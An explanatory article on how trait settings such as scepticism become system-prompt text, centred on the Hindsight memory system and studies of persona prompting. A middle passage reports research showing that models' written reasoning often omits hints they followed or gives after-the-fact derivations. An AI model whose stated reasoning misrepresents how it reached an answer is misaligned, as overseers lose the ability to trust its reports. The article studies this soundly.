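# Personality settings in system prompts: how numbers become instructions, and whether they change how a language model reasons

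## Trait settings, system prompts and the difference between tone and reasoning

Developers who build on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, often want it to behave differently for different jobs, such as being more sceptical when checking facts and more empathetic when counselling. Some systems let developers set traits such as scepticism and empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. Software then turns these numbers into text in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts. Experiments are needed to tell whether this text changes how the model handles evidence and what it decides, or only how its answers sound.

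Latimer's *How We Built Disposition-Aware Agents That Actually Think Differently* gives an example from Hindsight, a memory system for AI agents (models that can call tools such as a search function). Two agents with the same model, tools and stored notes about a team are asked whether the team is ready for next week's product launch. The first agent, with scepticism set to 2, literalism to 2 and empathy to 4, answers that things look on track because the marketing materials are done and engineering closed its last blocker yesterday. It adds that it might be worth checking in with Sarah, who mentioned feeling stretched thin. The second agent, with scepticism set to 5, literalism to 4 and empathy to 2, answers that only three of the five items on the launch checklist are complete, the quality-assurance sign-off has not changed status in three days, and the notes contain no sign that Sarah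 has finished the partner emails. It recommends verifying before anyone confirms readiness.

This is a vendor's illustration of its own product. Latimer reports no repeated runs, and all three settings differ between the agents, so the second agent's caution could have come from scepticism, literalism or low empathy. Still, the example shows why someone would want such a control, and that two answers can differ at once in their wording, the facts the agent looked for and the advice.

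### How a system prompt acts on a model

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell a model how to behave. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one used in the Claude apps. It appears at the start of every conversation, provides recent information such as the company's current products, and encourages certain behaviours, including discussing topics factually and objectively. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API do not get that text and write their own.

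Model makers also train their models to give such text priority. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks system messages first, developer messages second and user messages third when their instructions conflict.

The text works through the way these models write. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. Let c stand for the system prompt, x for the user's question, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer y, in the notation of *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), is π(y | x, c), and it breaks down as

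π(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | c, x) × p(y₂ | c, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | c, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The system prompt c appears in every factor, so a sentence in it about scepticism can affect every word the model writes, including any reasoning or search requests. It can also affect later words indirectly, because an opening such as "three of five items" makes some continuations more likely than others. The formula does not determine the size of these effects, which could be close to zero.

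A numeric trait setting has to become text because an ordinary language model has no separate input for a trait such as scepticism. Its input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for gpt-oss has 201,088 entries. A setting that stays in a configuration file can still affect the software around the model, for instance by capping the number of searches, but it cannot affect the model itself. Developers with deeper access can also use fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, or activation steering, which changes its internal values while it runs.

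Some graded settings work well as text. The gpt-oss models take a keyword such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, with low, medium and high as the options. On the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. But OpenAI had trained the models on these three levels. *e1* (2025) reports a similar result for a finer scale. After training, a higher effort value in the prompt brought longer answers and higher accuracy overall on mathematics problems. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model that also learned its three effort levels in fine-tuning, with a dedicated token for each level instead of a keyword. An off-the-shelf model has usually had no such training for a setting like "skepticism=4", so the effect of adding it to the prompt depends on whatever associations the word and the digit acquired in the model's general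 training.

### Traits, profiles and personas

In psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. For a model, it should mean only a pattern that appears across many of its answers. *LLM Persona Unlearning* offers a way to define this precisely. Let s(x, y) measure how strongly the answer y to question x shows the pattern. The model's expression of the pattern under system prompt c is the average of s over answers drawn from π(y | x, c). This separates the request from the behaviour, since a prompt can call for extreme scepticism and barely change the average. A single answer, like either of the two about the launch, is one draw from a distribution, so it is weak evidence about the average.

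A trait setting is a number that specifies how strongly a model should show a trait, such as scepticism 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. An agent's disposition profile is its full set of trait settings. Verbalisation turns these settings into text for the prompt. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), the technical paper on Hindsight, treats it as a function that takes a profile and returns a string. The string can be a sentence of description or just the trait's name and number, and a 4 may not have the same effect in both forms.

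Persona prompting is the broader practice of telling a model in its prompt to act as a certain kind of person or with certain traits. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes it as assigning a role or identity (an expert, a character, even an object) to steer the model's knowledge, tone and style. A disposition profile converted from numbers into words is also a persona prompt, so experiments on ordinary persona prompts, such as "You are a cardiologist", are relevant to trait settings too.

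Many such experiments take their traits from the Big Five, the description of personality academic psychologists use most. It rates people on five scales: openness (curiosity, interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trust, cooperation, sympathy) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Scepticism, literalism and empathy are not among the five, though high agreeableness overlaps with empathy and low agreeableness with scepticism. Prompted personalities do show up in a model's answers to personality questionnaires, but those answers can differ from how the model behaves, as *Consistent but Biased* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies.

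### Tone, procedure and conclusion

Tone is how an answer is worded, and it shows in word choice. In the launch example, the first agent calls the team "cautiously optimistic" and the second lists open items. Procedure is which steps and evidence the model uses, and it shows in which sources the model checks and in what order. The second agent reports that it searched the raw records for a confirmed sign-off and found none. Conclusion is which option the model picks, in this case "on track" or "verify first".

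An agent's tone, procedure and conclusion can change separately. An agent reviewing a launch might open with "I'm not convinced", consult the same two notes as before, and still approve the launch, so that only its tone has changed. Another might check five sources instead of two, find that they all agree, and reach the same conclusion as before. A third might reject the launch without any extra checking, simply because a prompt full of doubt makes "not ready" a more likely thing to write. The third agent is a problem for a developer who wants a careful reviewer, because its answer looks diligent but it is biased and would reject a sound launch about as readily as a bad one.

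Research on persona prompts has begun to make a similar distinction. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a request to analyse something "as an experienced security engineer" specifies criteria and priorities as well as a manner of speaking. They score knowledge, function and style separately. A persona raised the scores for expert depth on most of their eight models, though not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it can change more than style. However, they grade the finished text, not the process that produced it. They define procedural fidelity, for example, as whether a plan or checklist contains the components a user needs, and a model could write a complete checklist without having checked anything itself.

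Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the sceptical agent's chain of thought includes "let me double-check the source", that does not by itself show that the setting changed the agent's procedure. Reasoning text is also output, and the system prompt conditions it exactly as it conditions the answer. A prompt written to make the agent sceptical will therefore make sceptical-sounding reasoning more likely, whether or not anything else changes.

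There is also direct evidence that a model's reasoning text can differ from the process behind its answer. Researchers call the text faithful when it matches the computation the model performed. One way to test this is to put a hint towards a particular answer in the question. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) both found that models frequently follow such a hint without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, for the reasoning models Chen and colleagues tested, the models' reasoning text mentioned the hint in less than 20% of cases.

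A model's written reasoning can also include steps that did not contribute to its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. In some cases the model was given an answer and wrote a plausible derivation of it, but the circuits showed that it had reached the answer another way. Boppana and colleagues (2026), also cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found models that kept writing reasoning long after settling on an answer.

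Reasoning text still tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right, as Emmons and colleagues (2025) observed, and reasoning models do better on faithfulness tests than models without reasoning training. Intermediate steps are hard to skip in a long calculation but not in a judgement about whether a team seems ready, which is the kind of task where trait settings are supposed to matter. Developers also cannot look up how far to trust a given current model's reasoning text. As of November 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading AI developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, with differing methods, and Mayne and colleagues have run outside tests on 18 frontier models.

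The agent's actions are better evidence of its procedure. When a model works with tools, the surrounding software can log every search and every fetched document in order, regardless of what the model writes about them. But the log doesn't show whether the model used a document it fetched. An experimenter can test this by changing the evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes a similar test, in which the experimenter alters the part of the prompt given as decisive in the reasoning text and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implied. In the launch case, the experimenter would add the missing sign-off and a record that the partner emails went out. If the sceptical agent then approves the launch, its caution did rest on the gaps it named. If it still urges delay with nothing left to verify, the setting has probably influenced the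 conclusion directly.

### Personality controls in consumer products

ChatGPT offers the public similar settings. According to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), its earlier presets included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that graded controls followed that December. OpenAI now lists seven personalities: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026) also describes four controls (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emojis), each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI intends these settings to affect only tone. It states that a personality guides how ChatGPT communicates without changing its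 abilities or safety rules, and that turning warmth down should not change an answer's length or completeness.

OpenAI's own sample answers differ slightly in their conclusions, although OpenAI presents the personality settings as matters of style. Asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Default sample begins "Technically… maybe" and the Candid sample begins "not really". Another user asks whether they are overthinking an hour's silence after someone read their message. The Professional sample replies that they probably are, while the Efficient sample replies that they cannot conclude anything without more data. There is only one sample per personality, so ordinary variation between runs could explain these differences.

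A preset personality may also be trained into a model as well as set by a prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the system prompt for a personality called Nerdy, which cast the model as a playful, wise mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI had also trained its models to take on this personality, using a reward that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, because that model's training had begun before the company found the cause.

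## How the Hindsight agent system turns three numbers into a prompt

Hindsight, the memory system behind the product-launch example, is open-source software from the company Vectorize. It keeps an agent's notes in a memory bank, and each bank has its own trait settings. Hindsight's developers have published two papers, a blog post and several versions of the documentation that explain how these settings reach the model. These accounts differ because the trait text changed form within a few months and one of the original settings disappeared.

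### The profile and its one published sentence

*Hindsight is 20/20*, the first of the two papers, describes the design as of December 2025. An agent's behavioural profile is Θ = (S, L, E, β). S, L and E are whole numbers from 1 to 5. S is scepticism (from trusting to sceptical), L is literalism (from flexible to literal), and E is empathy (from detached to empathetic). β is a bias strength between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the other three should shape the agent's opinions.

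Higher scepticism should make the agent evaluate claims more cautiously and give more weight to the quality of evidence. Higher literalism should make it attend to exact wording and explicit instructions, while lower literalism should let it infer unstated goals. Higher empathy should make it consider the effect on people and use more supportive language. Scepticism and literalism therefore mostly concern the agent's procedure, while empathy also concerns its tone.

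The paper gives one example of the text its verbalisation function, φ, produces from a profile: "You are generally trusting, interpret language flexibly, and are highly empathetic", followed by an ellipsis. It does not state which numbers produced this text. Low S, low L and high E would fit, but "generally trusting" could stand for a 1 or a 2. The three traits allow 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, not counting β, and a reader cannot reconstruct the text for the other combinations. The appendix prints the prompts for extracting facts, summarising entities, extracting opinions and grading benchmark answers, but not the trait text.

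### From a question to a stored opinion

The component that applies the profile is called CARA (Coherent Adaptive Reasoning Agents). When a question calls for a judgement, *Hindsight is 20/20* has it go through four steps:

1. It retrieves relevant memories. The software searches by meaning, by keyword, by links between memories and by date, merges the four ranked lists, and keeps as many of the best results as fit a token limit.
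2. It builds a system message from the agent's name, a short first-person background and the trait text φ(Θ).
3. The model receives this message with the memories and the question, and writes an answer and candidate opinions.
4. The software stores any new or changed opinions, separately from the facts.

The paper writes the first step as Recall(B, Q, k), where B is the memory bank, Q the question and k the token limit. The personality profile Θ is not an input, so an agent with scepticism 5 gets the same facts as one with scepticism 1 and cannot search for more. The setting can only affect how the model weighs those facts and words its answer. The first step also retrieves opinions, however, and these can differ because each agent formed them earlier under its own profile.

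The model gives each opinion a confidence score from 0 to 1. In the paper's printed prompt for extracting opinions, the model receives the question and the finished answer, and must restate any opinions in the first person and score each one. As printed, the prompt includes neither the retrieved facts nor the trait text, so the score depends largely on how the answer is worded. A firmly worded answer would probably score higher than a hedged one based on the same facts, and the system could then store that difference in tone as a difference in belief.

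When new facts arrive, a model judges how each one bears on the related opinions. The software then changes the confidence c by a fixed step α:

- if the fact reinforces the opinion, c becomes c + α, up to a maximum of 1;
- if it weakens the opinion, c becomes c − α, down to a minimum of 0;
- if it contradicts the opinion, c becomes c − 2α, with the same minimum;
- if it is neutral, c stays as it was.

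In the paper's example, an agent believes with confidence 0.70 that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science. Supporting evidence raises its confidence to 0.85, and later evidence about rival languages lowers it to 0.55, which fits α = 0.15 with one reinforcement and one contradiction. The rule does not include scepticism, though the paper suggests that a more cautious profile could use a smaller α and leaves this to future work.

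### What β was for

At β = 0, the agent's reasoning should rest mainly on facts, and the system message stresses objectivity and plays down the style. At 0.5, the message balances neutrality against the profile. At 1, it explicitly encourages stronger, more opinionated language in line with the traits. Like the traits, β can affect the model only through the wording of the prompt. *Hindsight is 20/20* doesn't include this wording or give a rule for the values in between.

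β also fits awkwardly with scepticism. Scepticism 5 is supposed to make an agent care more about evidence, yet β puts facts at one end of a scale and the agent's disposition at the other. Raising β for a sceptical fact-checker would strengthen the request to examine evidence and at the same time encourage it to sound more opinionated.

Hindsight later dropped the bias strength, β. In *HINDSIGHT*, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2026) define the profile by the three whole-number traits alone. They write that these traits together control how strongly the bank's accumulated beliefs shape the response, which is close to what β did, but they do not explain how a literalism of 5, for instance, would affect that strength. The current documentation does not include a bias strength either.

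### From Big Five decimals to "skepticism=5"

In early December 2025, developers still set the Big Five traits as decimals, according to *Reflect*, Hindsight's documentation page for the function that generates answers. The page's sample agent, a senior software architect, had an openness of 0.3 and a conscientiousness of 0.9. The page already included bias strength, with the same three reference points. The first paper then replaced the five decimals with three whole numbers.

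Latimer explains this change in his blog post of March 2026. He writes that, for the kind of control the developers needed, almost everything in the richer version could be reduced to three questions: how readily the agent trusts a claim, how far it reads beyond the exact text, and how much it weighs human impact against correctness. He gives no data to support this. He prefers whole numbers because people can discuss a 4 without worrying about the difference between 0.73 and 0.76. The same argument applies to β, though he does not mention β.

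The post also replaces the prose description of the agent's personality with numbers. In the code Latimer shows, the software writes the agent's name, its mission (a plain-language statement of its purpose), and then a single line such as "Disposition: skepticism=5, literalism=4, empathy=2". He argues that spelled-out instructions to be sceptical or empathetic bloat the prompt, conflict easily with the task's own instructions and become unmanageable across dozens of agents. His criticism doesn't exactly fit the sentence in the December paper, which describes the agent rather than giving it orders. But that sentence also connected the numbers to the behaviour explicitly, and without it the model has to work out what the numbers mean.

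The printed line does not define literalism or give the range of the scale. A 5 is extreme on a scale that ends at 5 but middling on one that ends at 10. Latimer writes that modern models are very good at picking up such cues, but he names no model and reports no comparison with the prose version. Hindsight works with models from many providers, so the same line could have a strong effect in one installation and almost none in another. Latimer also calls the traits architectural, although in his code they reach the model as prompt text, as the longer instructions would.

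*Hindsight Technical Research Report* (2026), an outside analysis of the public source code, supports the blog post's account. The report, also from March, gives the text in the system prompt as "Disposition: skepticism=3, literalism=2, empathy=4". Hindsight's current configuration guide, *Memory Banks*, sets each trait to 3 by default and lists the disposition as a section of the prompt, but it does not print that section's wording, so the documentation alone does not show whether the March format is still in use. Developers can check using a feature added in version 0.10.0, which previews the exact prompt without calling a model. They could save the prompt with scepticism set to 3, change the setting to 5 and compare the two versions.

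### Whether the traits affect what the agent looks up

Hindsight's *Changelog* lists a new agentic reflect in version 0.4.0. The model now requests its own searches instead of receiving a fixed set of memories. According to the current version of Hindsight's *Reflect*, it first checks mental models (saved answers to common questions), then observations (summaries the software builds from many facts), and then raw facts, for up to ten rounds. The trait line can influence each of these choices, so scepticism could now change how the agent searches, which was not possible in the December design.

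Latimer claims that higher scepticism leads to more tool calls, more verification and longer chains of reasoning, that higher literalism leads to narrower queries, and that higher empathy leads to more use of the user's history. He says these habits emerge from the traits and the tools together, and that the developers did not program them. But he gives no figures for these effects. The launch example is consistent with his account, but the post shows only the sceptical agent's answer and no log of its searches.

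The claim would be easy to test. Hindsight can return a record of every tool call with its answer. A developer could ask the same questions at each scepticism setting from 1 to 5, leave the other traits at 3, repeat each run and count the calls. Some calls would occur at any setting, because the software requires the agent to gather evidence before it answers and has it verify observations marked as out of date. More calls would not guarantee better answers, since an agent can repeat a failed search.

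The traits may have less influence in a newer, experimental mode. In this mode, Hindsight searches all the layers of memory at once, and a separate decision model removes irrelevant evidence and determines whether the rest is enough to answer the question. The documentation does not cover whether the decision model receives the trait settings. If it doesn't, a sceptical agent would have much less control over when the search stops.

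The status of the stored opinions is also uncertain. The *Hindsight Technical Research Report* found that the developers had deprecated them and that a database update deleted the existing ones. Four months later, Latimer and colleagues still describe opinions with confidence scores and a demonstration in which two agents form different opinions. But their appendix lists only world facts, experiences and observations as the memory types available through the public interface. They also acknowledge that they have not used formal user studies to validate how opinions change.

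A trait setting can have lasting effects even without stored opinions, because the agent first consults its mental models, which are saved answers. If a developer saves an answer from an agent with scepticism 5 and later lowers the setting to 2, the old answer can keep influencing new ones until someone refreshes it.

### The remote-work example

The developers illustrate the traits mainly with a pair of agents that receive the same facts about remote work and form opposite opinions. This example exists in four versions.

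| Where it appears | Agent in favour | Agent against or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, early documentation | High openness, low conscientiousness: remote work "unlocks creative flexibility" | Low openness, high conscientiousness: it "lacks the structure and accountability needed for consistent performance" |
| *Hindsight is 20/20*, main text | S = 1, L = 2, E = 5: it "enables creative flexibility" | S = 5, L = 5, E = 1: it "lacks the structure and accountability needed for consistent performance" |
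| *Hindsight is 20/20*, figure | S = 1, L = 2, E = 5: it is "a net positive" | S = 5, L = 5, E = 1: it "risks undermining consistent performance" |
| Hindsight, current documentation | Low scepticism, high empathy: the team "seems happier and more productive" | High scepticism, low empathy: the claims "need verification" |

The critical opinion is word for word the same in the first two rows, although the traits behind it are different. Two runs with different traits are very unlikely to have produced an identical sentence, so the quotations are probably written illustrations rather than recorded output. The older traits also explain the opinion better. An agent high in conscientiousness, which the early documentation describes as systematic and organised, might well care about structure and accountability. Scepticism, literalism and low empathy don't explain either concern.

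Even if the outputs were real, they could not show the effect of scepticism, because all three traits change at once, as in the launch example. The critical agent might undervalue flexibility because of its low empathy, or distrust informal arrangements because of its high literalism. To isolate scepticism, an experimenter would have to hold the other two traits at 3 and change only S. The paper also omits the facts the agents received, so readers cannot check which opinion fits the evidence better.

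The supposedly sceptical opinion asserts, without evidence, that remote work lacks the structure that consistent performance needs. By the paper's definition, high scepticism means reluctance to accept unsupported statements, so a sceptical agent should ask what the performance data show. This opinion is negative about remote work rather than careful about claims in either direction. The current documentation has a better example, in which the sceptical agent asks for the actual productivity metrics. The same wording already appears in Hindsight's *Reflect* for version 0.6. However, the newer example still changes scepticism and empathy together.

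### Presets that disagree

Both the documentation and the blog post recommend settings for particular jobs. They agree on some and differ on others.

| Job | Hindsight, documentation (S, L, E) | Latimer, blog post (S, L, E) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 2, 2, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Legal work | 5, 5, 2 | 3, 5, 2 |
| Research assistant | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Counselling or coaching | 2, 2, 5 | 2, 2, 5 |

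The two sources differ most on legal work, where one recommends the maximum scepticism and the other recommends the midpoint, two points lower. Latimer writes that developers can feel the difference between a 2 and a 4. If he is right, he and the documentation are recommending noticeably different legal assistants. If the gap makes no difference in practice, the five-point scale has finer steps than the differences in behaviour it produces. Neither source explains how its values were chosen.

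The documentation gives customer support and therapy agents the same three disposition numbers, so any difference between them has to come from the mission or another part of the prompt. The definitions also overlap. Hindsight describes a 1 on scepticism as accepting information "at face value" and a 5 on literalism as taking things "at face value". Its recommended code reviewer, with scepticism 4 and literalism 5, should therefore both question claims and take them at face value. The configuration guide avoids this conflict by defining high literalism as taking things exactly as stated, which concerns a sentence's meaning, not its truth.

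Latimer advises starting with all three traits at 3 and adjusting one at a time. This is better than copying a preset because the developer can see which trait made a difference. But he expects the developer to notice a difference within a few queries, and with so few it is easy to mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the setting.

### Dispositions and directives

Hindsight also has directives, which are written rules such as never recommending specific stocks. An agent must follow directives exactly, whereas a disposition is a soft influence that the agent may not always show. Directives without a tag apply to every answer, while tagged ones apply only to requests with matching tags, unless the developer asks for all of them.

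Hindsight's configuration guide states that the system rejects responses that violate a directive, but the *Hindsight Technical Research Report* describes directives as prompt text with stronger language than the traits and mentions no rejection step. The difference matters to developers because a check on the finished response can catch violations that the prompt failed to prevent.

Directives are also the kind of prose instructions that the blog post argues against. One example in the documentation tells the agent to always cite sources when making factual claims, which is close to what high scepticism is supposed to encourage. A developer who needs the agent to check something every time would still have to write an instruction for it.

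The mission can also produce behaviour that looks like the effect of a trait. In the documentation's sample code, a software architect agent has scepticism 4, with the comment that it questions new technologies. Its mission also includes a preference for simplicity over cutting-edge technology. If this agent turned down a new framework, either the mission or the scepticism setting could equally explain the decision. A fair test of the traits has to keep the mission and directives the same across all trait settings.

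### What the benchmark scores measured

*Hindsight is 20/20* reports results on two tests of long-term memory. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories, which in the version used here contain about 115,000 tokens across roughly 50 sessions. LoCoMo asks about long conversations between people. With gpt-oss-20b, Hindsight scored 83.6% on LongMemEval and 83.2% on LoCoMo. The same model scored 39.0% on LongMemEval when it received the full history without the memory system. Hindsight scored 89.0% and 85.7% with gpt-oss-120b, and 91.4% and 89.6% with Gemini 3 Pro writing the answers.

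In these experiments, scepticism, literalism and empathy were all set to 3, and β was set to 0.2. According to the paper, the benchmarks test factual recall, not reasoning shaped by a profile. That is a reasonable way to evaluate a memory system, but without a comparison between trait settings, the scores cannot show whether raising scepticism from 3 to 5 would make the answers more accurate, less accurate or only more cautious in tone. Latimer and colleagues repeat the scores in the later paper and add no experiment on the traits.

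LongMemEval's preference questions test whether an agent remembers and uses what the user likes, not whether the agent's own disposition has any effect. With Hindsight, gpt-oss-20b improved from 20.0% to 66.7% on these questions. A reader could mistake this gain for an effect of disposition, because the first paper calls the answers that CARA shapes "preference-conditioned".

The same benchmark could properly test the scepticism setting. Some of its questions have no answer in the chat history, so the correct response is to decline to answer. If the setting works as intended, an agent with scepticism at 5 should decline more of these questions than an agent at 1, while still answering the questions that the history does support. If it declined more of both kinds, the setting would only have made it more reluctant to answer.

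## Ways to write a trait level as text

Hindsight has written its trait settings as a descriptive sentence and, later, as a line of names and numbers. A developer can also explain the scale, attach degree words to adjectives, describe the behaviour expected at each level, or break intensity into parts such as how often the agent checks a claim. These formats differ in how much they explain. Unlike a bare "skepticism=4", a full description explains both the trait and the number, but it takes more work to write.

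The scepticism examples below are the author's own and have not been tested. In each, scepticism means how much support an agent needs before it treats a claim as true.

### Numbers, with and without a scale

The shortest format is a label and a number, from "Scepticism: 1" to "Scepticism: 5". Software can produce it for any trait without new text. But it leaves out where the scale ends, and whether 1 means the agent is trusting or just not especially sceptical.

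A longer version settles both points: "Scepticism is how much support you need before you treat a claim as true. On a scale from 1 (accept claims unless something contradicts them) to 5 (accept only claims you have confirmed), your scepticism is 4." Only the last digit changes between levels. Levels 2, 3 and 4 still have no description, so the model has to place them between the two ends.

Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, tested Big5-Scaler, a format that gives trait levels as numeric scores. Its simple prompt describes people with a high openness score as "imaginative, curious, and creative", then gives the model's own score, such as 7 out of 10, and does the same for the other Big Five traits. Its specific prompt instead defines 30 narrower traits, such as trust and modesty, and gives a score for each.

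For each combination of model, prompt and scale length, Cho and Cheong created 50 agents with random trait scores and had each one fill in two personality questionnaires about itself. These answers are called self-reports. The table shows the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical gap between the requested and reported scores after converting both to a 100-point scale.

| Model | Prompt | Out of 10 | Out of 25 | Out of 50 | Out of 100 |
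|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Simple | 31.0 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Specific | 29.6 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-25B | Simple | 25.8 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 28.5 |
| Mistral-25B | Specific | 29.4 | 32.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | Simple | 20.9 | 24.4 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | Specific | 29.4 | 32.1 | 30.3 | 32.2 |

Cho and Cheong conclude that a scale of 10 works best, and that short prompts beat detailed ones on Mistral and Phi-4. Short prompts did much better on Phi-4, but on Llama 3 the detailed prompt did slightly better at most scale lengths. The evidence for short scales is weaker, since a scale of 25 did worse than a scale of 50 in every row of the results. This may be because people rarely score things out of 25. Cho and Cheong did not test a scale of 5, which is the one Hindsight uses.

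The errors are also large. Cho and Cheong give no chance level for this test, but if they drew the scores evenly from the whole scale, a model that ignored its prompt and always reported 50 would have an error of about 29 to 32. Only the simple prompt on Mistral and Phi-4 had an error clearly below that. In another test, the prompts used the real scores of 17 graduate students, and the agents' error was about 1.8, compared with roughly 2.0 for random profiles.

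The same method looks much better when only one trait changes. Cho and Cheong raised one score from 0 to 90 in steps of 10 and held the other four at 50. With the simple prompt on Phi-4, the correlation between the requested and reported scores was above 0.9 for every trait, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Llama 3 8B was less reliable, with correlations for openness of 0.49 on one questionnaire and −0.24 on the other. Even when the correlation is high, the error can be large, because a model's scores can rise steadily while all of them are too high or squeezed into a narrow range.

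### Degree words and adjectives

With one or two pairs of opposite adjectives and a fixed set of degree words, software can generate every level:

- Level 1: "You are very trusting and very unquestioning."
- Level 2: "You are a bit trusting and a bit unquestioning."
- Level 3: "You are neither trusting nor doubtful, and neither unquestioning nor questioning."
- Level 4: "You are a bit doubtful and a bit questioning."
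- Level 5: "You are very doubtful and very questioning."

The degree words here follow *LMLPA* (2024), a personality assessment for language models, which applies the same five steps to 50 pairs of opposite adjectives.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) use nine levels in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They started with 70 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five, and expanded the list to 104. Each adjective can appear alone or with "a bit", "very" or "extremely", which gives four levels for the low end of a trait and four for the high end. The middle level uses "neither … nor". At level 7, an extraversion prompt reads "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". At level 4, the prompt uses the opposite adjectives, each with "a bit", so the model is described as a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic,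 a bit silent and so on.

They tested this on twelve models by changing one trait at a time. Each prompt also contained one of 50 short biographies, and the models answered a 300-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. For eleven models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80, so higher levels generally brought higher scores. The size of the change varied much more. GPT-4o's median score changed by about 3.5 points between the lowest and highest levels, out of a possible 4. The median for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model from 2023, changed by only 0.78.

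Serapio-García and colleagues also had four of the larger models write social media posts from the same prompts, and used separate software to rate the personality in the text. The average correlation between the requested level and this rating ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across the models. Social media posts mostly test tone and subject matter, so this result doesn't show that "very doubtful" would make an agent check more sources. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 and covers 18 models.

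Using several adjectives makes the request clearer, since "questioning" helps show which sense of "doubtful" the developer means. But the adjectives all describe a kind of person, so the model still has to infer what a very doubtful person would do with a launch checklist.

### Descriptions of behaviour

A developer can instead write out what the agent should do at each level:

- Level 1: "Treat statements in your sources as true unless another source contradicts them."
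- Level 2: "Treat statements in your sources as true, but check any that are surprising."
- Level 3: "Check the claims that your conclusion depends on. Accept the rest."
- Level 4: "Check the claims that your conclusion depends on against a second, independent source. List any you could not confirm."
- Level 5: "Check every factual claim against a second, independent source. Do not base your conclusion on any claim you could not confirm."

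These levels describe procedures, so a developer can compare them with the log of the agent's searches. If an agent at level 4 never opens a second source, it has not followed its setting. However, writing levels this way turns the trait into a set of ordinary instructions. If an agent checks claims because the level 5 text tells it to, that is weaker evidence of a general disposition than extra checking in response to "skepticism=5". This hardly matters to a developer who only needs the agent to check claims.

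Most published descriptions portray a character rather than list steps. One method, P2, has a language model expand trait words into a short portrait of a person. In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) wrote such portraits for the 16 traits in Cattell's 16 Personality Factors, an older and more detailed scheme than the Big Five, and gave them to three models. Each portrait should have raised the model's self-reported score on the matching trait, but the score fell for 11 of the 16 traits on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 on GPT-4o. After Claude received a portrait of a warm person, its warmth score fell by 2.6 points from 4.9 out of 5. The high starting score left little room for a rise, but it cannot explain such a large fall.

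A trait level can also be conveyed through sample answers. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that, among the prompts it compared for extraversion, showing the model a few examples produced the largest gap between high and low. On one test, however, nearly every answer then scored the maximum of 5, so examples may be a poor way to specify a level of 4.

### Splitting intensity into parts

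"More sceptical" could mean that an agent checks more claims, or that it checks the same claims more thoroughly. A rubric separates these possibilities. SAC (Specific Attribute Control), the method that Chittem and colleagues propose, defines intensity by five parts: frequency, depth, threshold, effort and willingness. Applied to scepticism, they might look like this:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
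|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: how often the agent checks a claim | Almost never | Seldom | Sometimes | Often | Always |
| Depth: what it examines | The claim itself | The surrounding passage | Also the date | Also the author | Also the original evidence |
| Threshold: what prompts a check | A direct contradiction | A surprising claim | A claim the conclusion depends on | Any claim without a source | Any claim |
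| Effort: most searches per claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Willingness: when it tells the user about a doubt | Only if asked | If it changes the answer | If it might change the answer | If it concerns a main claim | Always |

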